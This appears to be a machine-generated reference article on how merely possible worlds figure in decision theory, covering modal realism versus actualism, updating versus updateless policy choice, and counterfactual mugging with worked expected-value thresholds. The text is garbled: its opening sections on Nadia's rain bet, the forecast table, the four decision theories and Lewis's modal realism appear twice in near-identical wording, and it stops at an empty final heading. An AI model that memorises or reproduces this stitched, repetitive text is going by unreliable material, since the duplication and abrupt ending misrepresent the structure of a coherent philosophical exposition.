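# Merely possible worlds in decision theory: actualism, possibilism and what an agent should care about

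## What is a merely possible world, and what part does it play in a decision?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The standard method is to list the ways things might turn out, assign each a probability and a value, and pick the act with the highest probability-weighted average value. *The Actual and the Possible* (Pruss 2001) defines a possible world as "a complete way that a universe might have been", but a decision theorist needs only a full specification of everything the agent cares about. Every possible world except the actual one is unactualised, or merely possible.

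Most of what goes into an ordinary calculation therefore concerns things that never happen. Few people object to this while the agent does not yet know which world it is in. The dispute is about whether a world's value should still affect what the agent does once evidence has ruled that world out, and whether the answer depends on the world being, in some sense, real.

A small bet shows how merely possible worlds affect a decision. Nadia can buy, for $4, a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow. She gives rain a probability of 0.6 and cares only about the money here. If she buys the ticket, she gains $6 if it rains and loses $4 if it stays dry. If she declines, she gets nothing either way. Buying is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2 on average and declining is worth 0, so she should buy. Suppose it then rains. The dry world never came about, but the loss in it lowered the value of buying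 from 3.6 to 2. Had the ticket cost $7, the loss in the dry world would have made declining the better choice, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1.

Describing the bet with two worlds is a simplification. A complete world includes what Nadia does as well as the weather, so the bet involves four. In two of them, she does something she does not actually do. She cannot leave those out, because comparing acts means asking what would follow from each, including the ones she will reject.

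Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the general form that most theories share:

U(a) = Σ P(w; a) × V(w)

U(a) is the expected utility of act a, and the sum runs over the worlds w. V(w) is the value of w, and P(w; a) is its weight, which is the probability of w on the supposition that the agent does a. The world in which Nadia buys and it rains has weight 0.6 supposing she buys and weight 0 supposing she declines.

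### Updating, policies and four decision theories

Now let Nadia hear a weather forecast before she decides. Forecasts are fairly good but not perfect, and she starts with these weights:

| Circumstances | Weight before the forecast | Value of buying | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast wet, then rain | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Forecast wet, then dry | 0.1 | −4 | 0 |
| Forecast fine, then rain | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
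| Forecast fine, then dry | 0.3 | −4 | 0 |

The forecast is wet. The textbook response is updating: set the weight of every excluded world to zero and rescale the rest so that they again add up to one. If e is the evidence, the new weights are

Pₑ(w) = P(w) / P(e) if e is true in w, and 0 if it is not,

and the agent picks the act a with the highest Σ Pₑ(w; a) × V(w). The two wet-forecast rows had a total weight of 0.6, so rain now gets 0.5 / 0.6, or 5/6, and dry weather gets 1/6. Buying is worth 5/6 × 6 − 1/6 × 4, about 4.33. Nadia buys. After a fine forecast the weights would have been 1/4 and 3/4, buying would have been worth −1.5, and she would have declined.

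There is another way to get to an answer. A policy is a rule that lays down what to do for each thing the agent might observe. An agent that makes an updateless choice looks for the policy π with the highest

U(π) = Σ P(w; π) × V(w),

using the weights it held before the observation, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for what it has seen. Nadia has four policies. Always buying is worth 2, as before, and never buying is worth 0. Buying only after a wet forecast is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.6, and buying only after a fine one is worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.6. The best policy is to buy after a wet forecast and otherwise decline, which is exactly what she does if she updates.

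The two methods agree here because nothing that happens in the fine-forecast worlds depends on what Nadia does after a wet forecast. When she hears "wet" and chooses by policy, she still counts those worlds at full weight, but they make no difference to which act she should choose. Her sum splits into a part for each forecast, and she can maximise the parts separately. An agent cannot do this when the payoff in one world depends on what the agent would do on seeing something that it does not see in that world. If the ticket office had set its fine-weather prices by predicting how each customer behaves in wet weather, Nadia could no longer treat the forecasts one at a time, and the two methods could recommend different acts.

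In Kment's statement of the standard framework, the credence function, which gives the agent's probabilities, covers only the worlds that are possible as far as the agent knows, while the value function covers all possible worlds. So even in the standard framework, an agent still has preferences about worlds it has ruled out, but they don't affect its expected value calculations because it assigns those worlds no probability.

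Decision theorists disagree about updating and also about dependence, the link between a choice and an outcome that should count when one assigns a value to P(w; a). Four theories come up repeatedly in this report.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability, so that P(w; a) is the probability of w given that the agent does a. An act does well under EDT when learning that one had done it would be good news.

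Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act using the agent's beliefs about what it would cause, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. It does not favor an act merely because the act is a sign of a good outcome.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure. It evaluates each option by considering what would happen if the procedure gave that output everywhere it is run or accurately modeled. A prediction of the choice can then depend on the choice without being caused by it.

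In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent ranks whole policies using the weights it held before observing anything, as Nadia did in the second calculation. UDT's defenders usually combine this ranking with functional dependence.

CDT also uses worlds in a second way. Its simplest version weights each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, this outcome would result." Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces this version to Stalnaker and to Gibbard and Harper. On the usual account, such a conditional is true in a world when the outcome occurs in the closest worlds where the agent does a. The closest worlds are roughly those with the same history up to the choice and the same laws. So if Nadia declines and it rains, a world in which she bought makes it true that she would have won.

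Gallow shows how calculating a bet's value from the probabilities of what would happen if you took it can go wrong. Suppose you are offered a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and has a $1 prize, and there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true in any world, so both get probability zero. The bet's value is calculated as 0, the same as refusing, even though you would be certain to lose at least $99. Lewis's version of causal decision theory avoids this by using the chances that each outcome would have if you took the bet. If the chances are even, the bet is worth −$99.50.

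### What the other worlds might be

Possible worlds became a standard tool in the 1960s, when logicians used them to give exact meanings to "necessarily" (true in every world) and "possibly" (true in at least one). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes how the logic succeeded without settling what a world is.

David Lewis answered that the other worlds are universes as concrete as ours, a view called modal realism. Bricker's *David Lewis*, a guide to Lewis's main book on the subject, describes a world as a whole whose parts are all related to one another in space or time, and to nothing else. Nothing travels between worlds, and nothing in one has effects in another. Whatever could happen does happen in some world. For Lewis, "actual" is an indexical, a word like "here" whose reference depends on who is speaking. When Nadia calls the rainy world actual, she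 means only that it is the one she is in. A counterpart of hers, a different woman very like her, lives in a world where it is dry and is just as right to call that world actual.

Lewis first argued from ordinary speech. Everyone agrees that there are many ways things could have been. Taken literally, this means that such ways exist, and Lewis identified them with possible worlds. Stalnaker (1976), in *Possible Worlds*, objected that a way things could have been is something like a property the universe might have had, and a property can exist even if nothing has it. The argument therefore supports the existence of *ways*, but not of other universes. Lewis then argued instead that the hypothesis of concrete worlds is useful, because it lets us define necessity, counterfactuals and much else without taking any notion of possibility as basic. Bricker points out that this defence assumes that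 a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be true, an assumption Lewis noted but never questioned.

His argument for the indexical reading is better. If actuality were a special property that one world has and the others lack, my counterpart in another world would have just the evidence that I have for thinking himself actual, and he would be wrong. How could I know that I am not in his position? If "actual" means "in this world", the puzzle disappears. Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, replied that other theories can also explain why we are certain of our own actuality, and that Lewis's leaves out something we believe: the difference between Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz is more than a difference in how they are related to us. (Adams also had a moral objection, about evils that occur in some world whatever we do.)

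Pruss also raised a problem about induction. At least as many worlds share our history up to today and lose gravity tomorrow as share it and keep gravity. If being actual is just being *here*, then learning that one of these worlds is actual gives us no reason to expect gravity to last in it. I find the first step of this argument, from how many worlds there are to what one may expect, weaker than the rest, because a believer in Lewis's worlds can deny that probabilities are set by counting worlds.

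## What is a merely possible world, and what part does it play in a decision?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its acts will lead to. The standard method is to list the ways things might turn out, assign numbers to how likely and how good each one is, and pick the act with the highest average value, weighted by likelihood. Pruss (2001), in *The Actual and the Possible*, defines a possible world as "a complete way that a universe might have been", but a decision theorist needs only a full specification of everything the agent cares about. One world is actual, and the rest are unactualised, or merely possible.

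Most of what goes into an ordinary calculation therefore concerns things that never happen. Few people object to this while the agent does not yet know which world is its own. The dispute is over whether a world's value should still affect what the agent does after evidence has ruled that world out, and whether the answer depends on the world being, in some sense, real.

A small bet shows how a merely possible world can affect a decision. Nadia can buy, for $4, a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow. She gives rain a probability of 0.6 and cares only about the money here. If she buys and it rains, she gains $6; if she buys and it stays dry, she loses $4; if she declines, she gets nothing either way. Buying is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2 on average and declining is worth 0, so she should buy. Suppose it then rains. The dry world never came about, yet the loss in it lowered the value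 of buying from 3.6 to 2. If the ticket had cost $7, the loss in the dry world would have made declining the better choice, since 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1.

Describing the bet with two worlds is a simplification. A complete world includes what Nadia does as well as the weather, so the bet involves four worlds. In two of them, she chooses the act that she actually rejects. She cannot leave those out, because comparing acts means asking what would follow from each, including the one she will reject.

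Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the general form that most theories share:

U(a) = Σ P(w; a) × V(w)

U(a) is the expected utility of act a, the sum runs over the worlds w, and V(w) is the value of w. P(w; a) is the weight of w, which is its probability on the supposition that the agent does a. The world in which Nadia buys and it rains has weight 0.6 on the supposition that she buys and 0 on the supposition that she declines.

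### Updating, policies and four decision theories

Now let Nadia hear a weather forecast before she decides. Forecasts are fairly good but not perfect, and she starts with these weights:

| Circumstances | Weight before the forecast | Value of buying | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast wet, then rain | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Forecast wet, then dry | 0.1 | −4 | 0 |
| Forecast fine, then rain | 0.1 | 6 | 0 |
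| Forecast fine, then dry | 0.3 | −4 | 0 |

The forecast is wet. The textbook response is updating: set the weight of every excluded world to zero and rescale the rest so that they again add up to one. If e is the evidence, the new weights are

Pₑ(w) = P(w) / P(e) if e is true in w, and 0 if it is not,

and the agent picks the act a with the highest Σ Pₑ(w; a) × V(w). The two wet-forecast rows had a total weight of 0.6, so rain now gets 0.5 / 0.6, or 5/6, and dry weather gets 1/6. Buying is worth 5/6 × 6 − 1/6 × 4, about 4.33. Nadia buys. After a fine forecast the weights would have been 1/4 and 3/4, buying would have been worth −1.5, and she would have declined.

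There is another way to reach an answer. A policy is a rule that lays down what to do for each thing the agent might observe. An agent that makes an updateless choice looks for the policy π with the highest

U(π) = Σ P(w; π) × V(w),

using the weights it held before the observation, and then does whatever that policy prescribes for what it has seen. Nadia has four policies. Always buying is worth 2, as before, and never buying is worth 0. Buying only after a wet forecast is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 2.6, and buying only after a fine one is worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.6. The best policy is to buy after a wet forecast and otherwise decline, which is exactly what she does if she updates.

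When Nadia hears "wet" and chooses by policy, her sum still includes the fine-forecast worlds at full weight. They make no difference to the act because nothing that happens in them depends on what she does after a wet forecast. The sum therefore splits into a part for each forecast, and she can maximise the parts separately, which is why the two methods agree. The split fails when the payoff in one world depends on what the agent would do on seeing something that it does not see in that world. If the ticket office had set its fine-weather prices by predicting how each customer behaves in wet weather, Nadia could no longer treat the forecasts one at a time, and the two methods could recommend different acts.

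In Kment's statement of the standard framework, the credence function, which gives the agent's probabilities, covers only the worlds that are possible as far as the agent knows, while the value function covers all possible worlds. So even on the orthodox picture, an agent can still have preferences about worlds it has excluded, but those preferences no longer affect its expected value calculations because the excluded worlds have no probability.

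Decision theorists disagree about dependence as well as updating. Dependence is the link between a choice and an outcome that should count when one assigns a value to P(w; a). Four theories matter here.

In evidential decision theory (EDT), P(w; a) is the ordinary conditional probability of w given that the agent does a. An act does well under EDT when learning that one had done it would be good news.

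Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what the agent believes it would cause, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence. If an act is only a sign of a good outcome, that outcome does not count in the act's favor.

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. It ranks each act by what would follow if the procedure output that act wherever anything runs or accurately models the procedure. Someone's prediction of the choice can then depend on the choice, even though the choice does not cause the prediction.

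Updateless decision theory (UDT) ranks whole policies by the weights the agent held before observing anything, as Nadia did in the second calculation. Its defenders usually combine this with functional dependence.

CDT also uses worlds to determine what would result from each act. Its simplest version, which Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* traces to Stalnaker and to Gibbard and Harper, weights each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, this outcome would result". On the usual account, this conditional is true in a world if the outcome occurs in the closest worlds where the agent does a. The closest worlds are roughly those with the same history up to the choice and the same laws. So if Nadia declines and it rains, a world in which she bought makes it true that she would have won.

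Gallow shows how this can go wrong. Suppose you are offered a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if you win a coin toss, and there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Then neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true in any world, so both get probability zero. The bet is certain to lose at least $99, yet it gets a value of 0, the same as refusing. David Lewis avoided this by weighing what the *chances* would be if you took the bet, which makes it worth −$99.50 when the chances are even.

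### What the other worlds might be

Possible worlds became a standard tool in the 1960s, when logicians used them to give exact meanings to "necessarily" (true in every world) and "possibly" (true in at least one). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes how the logic succeeded without settling what a world is.

Lewis's answer, modal realism, is that the other worlds are universes as concrete as ours. *David Lewis*, Bricker's guide to Lewis's main book on the subject, sets out the view that a world is a whole whose parts are all at some distance in space or time from one another, and from nothing else. Nothing travels between worlds, and nothing in one has effects in another. Whatever could happen does happen in some world. For Lewis, "actual" is an indexical, a word like "here" whose reference depends on where the speaker is. When Nadia calls the rainy world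 actual, she means only that it is the one she is in. In another world, a counterpart of hers, a different woman very like her, stands under a dry sky and is just as right to call that world actual.

Lewis first argued for possible worlds from ordinary speech. Everyone agrees that there are many ways things could have been. Taken at face value, this means that such ways exist, and Lewis held that they are the worlds. Stalnaker (1976), in *Possible Worlds*, replied that a way things could have been is something like a property that the universe might have had, and a property can exist even if nothing has it. So the argument supports the existence of *ways* but not of other universes. Lewis then argued instead that the hypothesis of concrete worlds is useful because it lets us define necessity, counterfactuals and much else without taking any notion of possibility as basic. As Bricker points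 out, this defence assumes that a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be true, which Lewis noted but never questioned.

His argument for the indexical reading is better. If actuality were a special property that one world has and the others lack, Nadia's counterpart would have just the evidence that Nadia has for thinking herself actual, and she would be wrong. How could Nadia know that she is not in that position? If "actual" means "in this world", the puzzle disappears. Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, replied that other theories can also explain why people are certain of their own actuality, and that Lewis's leaves out something we believe: the difference between Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz is more than a difference in how they are related to us. (Adams also had a moral objection, about evils that occur in some world whatever anyone does.)

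Pruss also raised a problem about induction. At least as many worlds share our history up to today and lose gravity tomorrow as share it and keep gravity. If being actual is just being *here*, then learning that one of these worlds is actual gives us no reason to expect gravity to last in it. The argument is probably weakest in its first step, which infers what one may expect from how many worlds there are. A believer in Lewis's worlds can deny that probabilities depend on the number of worlds.

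Most philosophers want to use possible worlds without accepting that other universes exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* defines possibilism as the view that there are things that are not actual but could have been. It defines actualism as the view that there could not have been any such things, so whatever exists is actual. An actualist who wants to use possible worlds has to construct them from things that actually exist.

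Adams built possible worlds out of propositions. His "world-story" is a maximal consistent set, which contains one member of every pair of contradictory propositions, and all its members could be true together. If the only propositions to settle were that it rains and that Nadia buys a ticket, there would be four such sets, one for each combination. That Nadia wins in some possible world then means that the proposition that she wins belongs to some world-story. Other philosophers use sets of sentences in a rich enough language. Alvin Plantinga used states of affairs, such as Nadia's holding a winning ticket, and took a world to be a possible state of affairs so complete that it includes or precludes every other. Stalnaker took worlds to be ways things might have been and saw no need to reduce them to anything else. On all these accounts, merely possible worlds exist as abstract objects, but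 no universe fits them. Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, called all such accounts "ersatzist", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* adds fictionalism to the list of rivals, on which talk of worlds resembles talk of characters in a novel.

The substitutes have drawbacks. Adams's definition uses the phrase "could be true together", so it cannot explain possibility to someone who does not already understand it, as Lewis claimed his account could. People who never existed are a harder case. On what Plantinga calls the Canonical Conception, each world has its own domain of objects, some of which may not exist in the actual world. Pope Francis had no children but might have had one. If nobody could have had different parents, then no actual person could have been that child, and the possibilist will say that a merely possible person makes it true that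 he might have had one. Plantinga replied that this is made true by an actual but unexemplified property, the property of being that very person. Others hold that the child actually exists but happens not to be concrete. Neither reply is much closer to common sense than possibilism.

Lewis himself is hard to place. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Possibilism and Lewisian Possibilism* explains, he believed in things that are not part of this world, which makes him a possibilist by his own use of "actual"; but he also held that everything exists in the same full sense as we do, which classical possibilists deny. Bricker has proposed a variant with Lewis's universes and one difference, that ours alone has an absolute property of actuality. (A debate in ethics about whether one's own predictable future choices affect what one ought to do now also uses the names "actualism"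 and "possibilism", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out, and it is a different dispute.)

### The same sum on every account

Decision theorists often use something much less detailed than a possible world. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility its best-known axioms in the 1950s, described a decision using "states", which need only differ in ways that matter to the choice. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is deciding whether to add a sixth. This decision needs only two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten.

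A state of this kind stands for a large class of worlds. On Lewis's rule, which Gallow sets out, the value of a proposition is the average value of the worlds in which it is true, each weighted by its probability given that proposition. The total is therefore the same however we divide a class of worlds. If Nadia splits rain into heavy rain (0.2) and drizzle (0.4), rain contributes 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 6 to the value of buying, which is still 3.6.

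The formula doesn't settle what the worlds are, because it uses only a set of points, with a weight and a value for each. If we replace each of Lewis's universes with the set of propositions true there and keep the same two numbers, every sum stays the same. Stalnaker compared the two approaches and found that they impose the same structure once we add to Adams's theory the assumptions that necessarily equivalent propositions are identical and that, for any set of propositions, there is a proposition true exactly when all of them are. Bricker (1983) likewise shows that the standard theory can support reducing worlds to propositions or propositions to worlds. Stalnaker's first assumption is contestable, since it makes all mathematical truths the same proposition, and an agent can be sure of one theorem and unsure of another. But that dispute is about how finely to divide the possibilities,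 and treating worlds as concrete universes helps no more with it than treating them as sets does.

Sutton (2010), in *The Epoch of Incredulity*, thinks decision theorists should be very wary of possible worlds. Lewis had called possible worlds a paradise for philosophers. Sutton replies that they are a minefield for decision theorists, because what matters most in a decision is what is probable, and what is possible has little to do with it.

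Sutton was criticising a proposed solution to the two-envelope problem. In the problem, as de Canson (2017) describes it in *The Paradox of the Two Envelopes*, one of two envelopes holds twice as much as the other, you have picked one, and you may switch. If yours holds x, the other holds x/2 or 2x with equal probability, so switching seems to be worth ½ × x/2 + ½ × 2x = 1.25x, against x for staying. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch straight back. Bernard Katz and Doris Olin had tried to find the mistake using possible worlds and counterfactual conditionals, and Sutton argued that any such attempt is misguided. Katz and Olin (2010) replied in *Conditionals, Probabilities, and Utilities* that they had blamed conditional reasoning for only one of two versions of the paradox, and that Sutton's own way of assigning utilities leads to absurdity.

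The simple version suggests that considering possible worlds can help. Let the amounts be $10 and $20. In one world you hold the $10 and in the other the $20, so staying and switching are each worth $15. Listing the worlds shows that the paradoxical calculation used one letter for an amount that differs between them. Sutton is still right that being possible is not enough to give a world weight in a decision. There are possible worlds in which Nadia's ticket pays a million dollars, and she is right to ignore them. But his advice to attend to the probable doesn't settle which probabilities an agent should use once it has learned something. If it uses its updated probabilities, the worlds it has ruled out get no weight. An updateless agent also goes by probabilities, but uses the ones it had earlier.

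Whether other worlds exist, and as what, is a separate question from whether they count in a choice after the evidence has excluded them. A modal realist can believe in countless other universes and give weight only to those that might still be her own, given the evidence. Someone who is an actualist, and thinks the fine-forecast world is only a set of propositions, can still choose by a policy that gives that world full weight.

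On the actual-world view, excluded worlds get no weight. On the existence view, they count because they are real, and on the preference view, they count because the agent's preferences extend to them, whether or not they are real. Only the existence view depends on Lewis being right that such universes exist. If he was wrong, the existence view gives no reason to consider excluded worlds.

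## Should a world ruled out by the evidence still count?

Nadia's two methods agreed because nothing in the fine-forecast worlds depended on what she would do after a wet forecast. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which they disagree. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells Nadia that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Nadia knows all of this is true. Should she pay?

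Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Paying changes nothing else in Nadia's world, and she will never meet Omega again. She first hears of the game after the toss, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand. (With notice, she could have signed a contract that cost her $1,000 if she kept the $100, which would have made paying the cheaper option.) On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a chance event can turn out differently in different branches of the universe, all of them real, so someone might pay for the sake of a branch where the coin landed heads. In a postscript, Nesov therefore assumes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly every branch.

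Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. If Nadia updates after the toss, only the tails world has any weight, so paying is worth −100 and refusing is still worth 0. The two methods disagree because the prize in the heads world depends on what she does in the tails world.

Both sums are correct. One way to reconcile them is to treat them as answers to different questions, one about which policy is best to have and the other about which act is best now. *Coherent Care*, an essay defending a form of UDT, rejects this approach. It judges a decision procedure by its average results when put into a problem, and on average those who accept Omega's deal do better. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) similarly argues that an agent choosing by policy can always act as if it had updated, while an agent that updates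 cannot always act as if it had chosen by policy, so choosing by policy does better wherever the two methods recommend different things.

These arguments will not persuade someone who thinks that excluded worlds no longer count. Averaging over heads and tails already gives the heads world full weight, which is the point in dispute. In the tails world, where Nadia actually is, people who refuse end up $100 richer than people who pay. Choosing by policy also requires a prior, a set of weights from before the agent learned anything, and *Coherent Care* acknowledges that it is unclear what a real agent's prior is.

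*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent card game in which no predictor announces anything. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob cannot see her face, but he is good at working out how she thinks. Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one. That policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses only 25 cents each time. Yet once she has seen that her card is low, hiding it costs her 25 cents and helps her only in a world that she has ruled out.

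A commenter on Nesov's post offered a more everyday comparison. While you are out, a friend spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000. Your ticket loses, and he asks for his money back. One reader thought you owe it to him. Others pointed out that you have a friendship to maintain, and that the example does not include the condition that he would have withheld the prize from someone who wouldn't repay him. The friendship is a reason to pay that depends only on the actual world, and without that condition, your willingness to repay doesn't affect what happens if the ticket wins. So the case gives little support to paying Omega.

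### The three views applied to Omega's request

On the actual-world view, once the coin lands tails, the heads world no longer matters to Nadia's decision. She may still wish that the coin had landed heads, but that wish has no bearing on what she should do. She will never receive the $10,000, so she refuses.

On the existence view, the answer depends on whether a heads world exists. If Lewis was right, there is a universe in which a woman very like Nadia sees the coin land heads. Nadia learns from the tails result that she is not that woman, but the woman still exists, so the $10,000 keeps its weight. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, asks why one should give zero weight to unobserved worlds if all possible worlds exist. If no heads world exists, the existence view gives the same answer as the actual-world view. A person who accepts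 quantum branches but not Lewis's universes will find almost no heads worlds to care about, because of Nesov's postscript.

On the preference view, Nadia can care about what happens on heads whether or not a heads world exists. She is certain that the coin landed tails, but she prefers losing $100 on tails and gaining $10,000 on heads to getting nothing either way, and seeing the coin does not change that preference. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes this as having intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds. Believing that those worlds exist is one possible reason for such preferences, and the post allows for others. Such preferences could lead even an agent that met Omega in its first moment of existence, with no earlier chance to commit, to pay.

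*Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* dismisses the preference view as a formal trick, arguing that you would not care about something unless you felt, at gut level, that it was real. This psychological claim may be true of many people, but it does not show that a preference about an unreal world would be inconsistent. In his first post on UDT, Dai suggested that an agent should by default take every mathematical structure into account, because we cannot rule out that they all exist physically or that "we have direct preferences on mathematical structures", which would not require the structures to exist physically.

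(If Omega had used the parity of a digit of π instead of a coin, the excluded case would be a logical impossibility, and it would be much harder to say that it is real or that anyone should care about it.)

### How much concern does paying require?

Nadia does not have to choose between ignoring the heads world and caring about it as much as her own. Let L be the weight that she gives the heads world after the toss, relative to a weight of 1 for the tails world. If she updates fully, L is 0. If she keeps the weights that she had before the toss of a fair coin, L is 1. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts her correctly, whether she would pay or refuse. Then:

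Value of paying = −100 + L × 10,000 × q

Value of refusing = L × 10,000 × (1 − q)

Refusing has some value because Omega may wrongly expect her to pay and hand over the prize on heads anyway. Subtracting one line from the other, paying is better when L × 10,000 × (2q − 1) is more than 100. For any q above 0.5, that means

L > 0.01 / (2q − 1).

This threshold is the reference's own arithmetic, not Nesov's. It assumes that Nadia values money in proportion to its amount.

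| Probability that Omega is right (q) | Nadia should pay if L is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.0125 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 0.505 | 1 |

If Omega predicts perfectly, Nadia should pay even if she cares only a fiftieth as much about the heads world as about her own. To justify refusing, she would have to discount the heads world by at least 99%. So if someone has even a vague sense that what might have happened matters a little, they are committed to paying, at least when Omega is reliable and they accept this kind of dependence. When q = 0.5, Omega's guesses are unrelated to what Nadia would do, so no amount of concern for the heads world could justify paying.

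The threshold is this low because the prize is a hundred times the payment. If Omega offered $150 instead of $10,000 and never made a mistake, L would have to exceed 100/150, or about 0.67. A person who cared half as much about the heads world as about the actual one would then refuse.

L also depends on how likely the excluded world was. If the coin had only one chance in a thousand of landing heads, an agent that kept its old weights in full would have an L of 1/999, about 0.001, which is too low to justify paying even a perfect predictor. The expected value of paying, calculated before the toss, is also negative: 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −89.9. For the same reason, quantum branches would justify paying a perfect predictor only if heads came up in more than about 1% of them, by whatever measure the agent uses to weigh branches.

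So far the heads world has been the only excluded world with money at stake. Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduced No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If excluded worlds count, so do those in which Nadia would have met No-mega. Suppose she initially had a probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of meeting Omega. With perfect predictors, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

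An agent that keeps its old weights cannot dismiss No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up, because that would be updating. It has to argue instead that No-mega was improbable to begin with. That may well be right, but it makes the verdict on counterfactual mugging depend on a prior over strange predictors as well as on the coin.

### Why concern is not enough

Suppose now that Nadia cares about the heads world as much as her own, so that L is 1, and that she follows CDT. Handing over $100 in the tails world causes nothing in the heads world. Let k be her probability that Omega gives out the prize there. For her, k is the same whatever she does:

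Value of paying = −100 + L × 10,000 × k

Value of refusing = L × 10,000 × k

Refusing is $100 better at every value of L. Even if she cared about the heads world a thousand times as much as her own, she would still refuse, because she does not think her payment benefits it. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* likewise finds that preferences about counterfactual worlds can lead followers of EDT to pay, but not orthodox followers of CDT.

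If Nadia counts evidential dependence, k changes with her choice. Learning that she pays would be evidence that Omega predicts payment in the heads world, so k is q if she pays and 1 − q if she refuses. Substituting those values gives the same threshold as above. Functional dependence also gives this threshold, because Omega predicts her choice by modelling her decision procedure.

A complete world includes what Omega does, so there are at least two heads worlds, one in which Omega hands over the prize and one in which it doesn't. Nadia's choice affects how the weight is divided between these two worlds without changing either one. With a perfect predictor, the prize world gets all the weight if her policy is to pay and none if her policy is to refuse. A believer in Lewis's universes has more trouble here, because both worlds exist whatever Nadia does.

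Dependence without concern does not lead to paying either, because if L is 0, the prize drops out of the sum however closely it is tied to her choice. This explains the verdict in the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* that followers of both CDT and EDT refuse to pay, while followers of UDT pay. EDT in its usual form includes updating, so its followers give the heads world no weight, even though paying would be good news about what happens there. A follower of ordinary CDT lacks both the concern and the dependence, and would need both to pay.

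The table below assumes that q is above 0.505 and that anyone who counts the heads world gives it an L of 1. Its columns are kinds of dependence, not complete decision theories, which usually include a position on updating.

| View | Causal dependence | Evidential dependence | Functional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual-world view | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Existence view, if the heads world is real | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
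| Existence view, if it is not real | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Preference view | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

Two people can therefore refuse to pay Omega for different reasons. One may follow CDT and care a great deal about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, while the other may follow EDT and not care about that at all. Persuading the first to pay would take an argument about what a choice can affect, and persuading the second would take one about what is worth caring about.

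### Worlds that exist and worlds that count

The three views fit into a grid of whether other worlds exist and whether excluded worlds count in a choice:

| | Excluded worlds count | Excluded worlds do not count |
|---|---|---|
| **Other worlds exist** | Existence view; preference view | Actual-world view |
| **Other worlds do not exist** | Preference view | Actual-world view; existence view |

Only the existence view changes column, so a person who holds it has to settle the metaphysics before knowing whether to pay.

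Lewis firmly believed that other possible worlds exist, but he did not think they should affect what we do. Adams had objected that if every evil occurs in some world anyway, it is hard to see what is wrong with bringing one about in ours. Lewis replied in a section of his 1986 book titled "A Road to Indifference?". *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism* (sordavie, 2004) quotes part of his reply, in which he says that wanting to live is an "egocentric" want. A person who wants to live wants more than for somebody like them to survive in some world.

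Lewis died in 2001, eight years before Nesov's post, so we can only infer how he would have answered Omega. If Nadia's desire for money is egocentric in the same way, $10,000 in a counterpart's pocket does not satisfy it. Lewis was also a causal decision theorist who held that nothing in one world affects anything in another, so he would have had reason to refuse even if he had cared about the counterpart as much as about himself. Someone who believes in his universes and thinks that Nadia should pay has to disagree with him on both points.

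## What do the three views recommend in Newcomb's problem and its variants?

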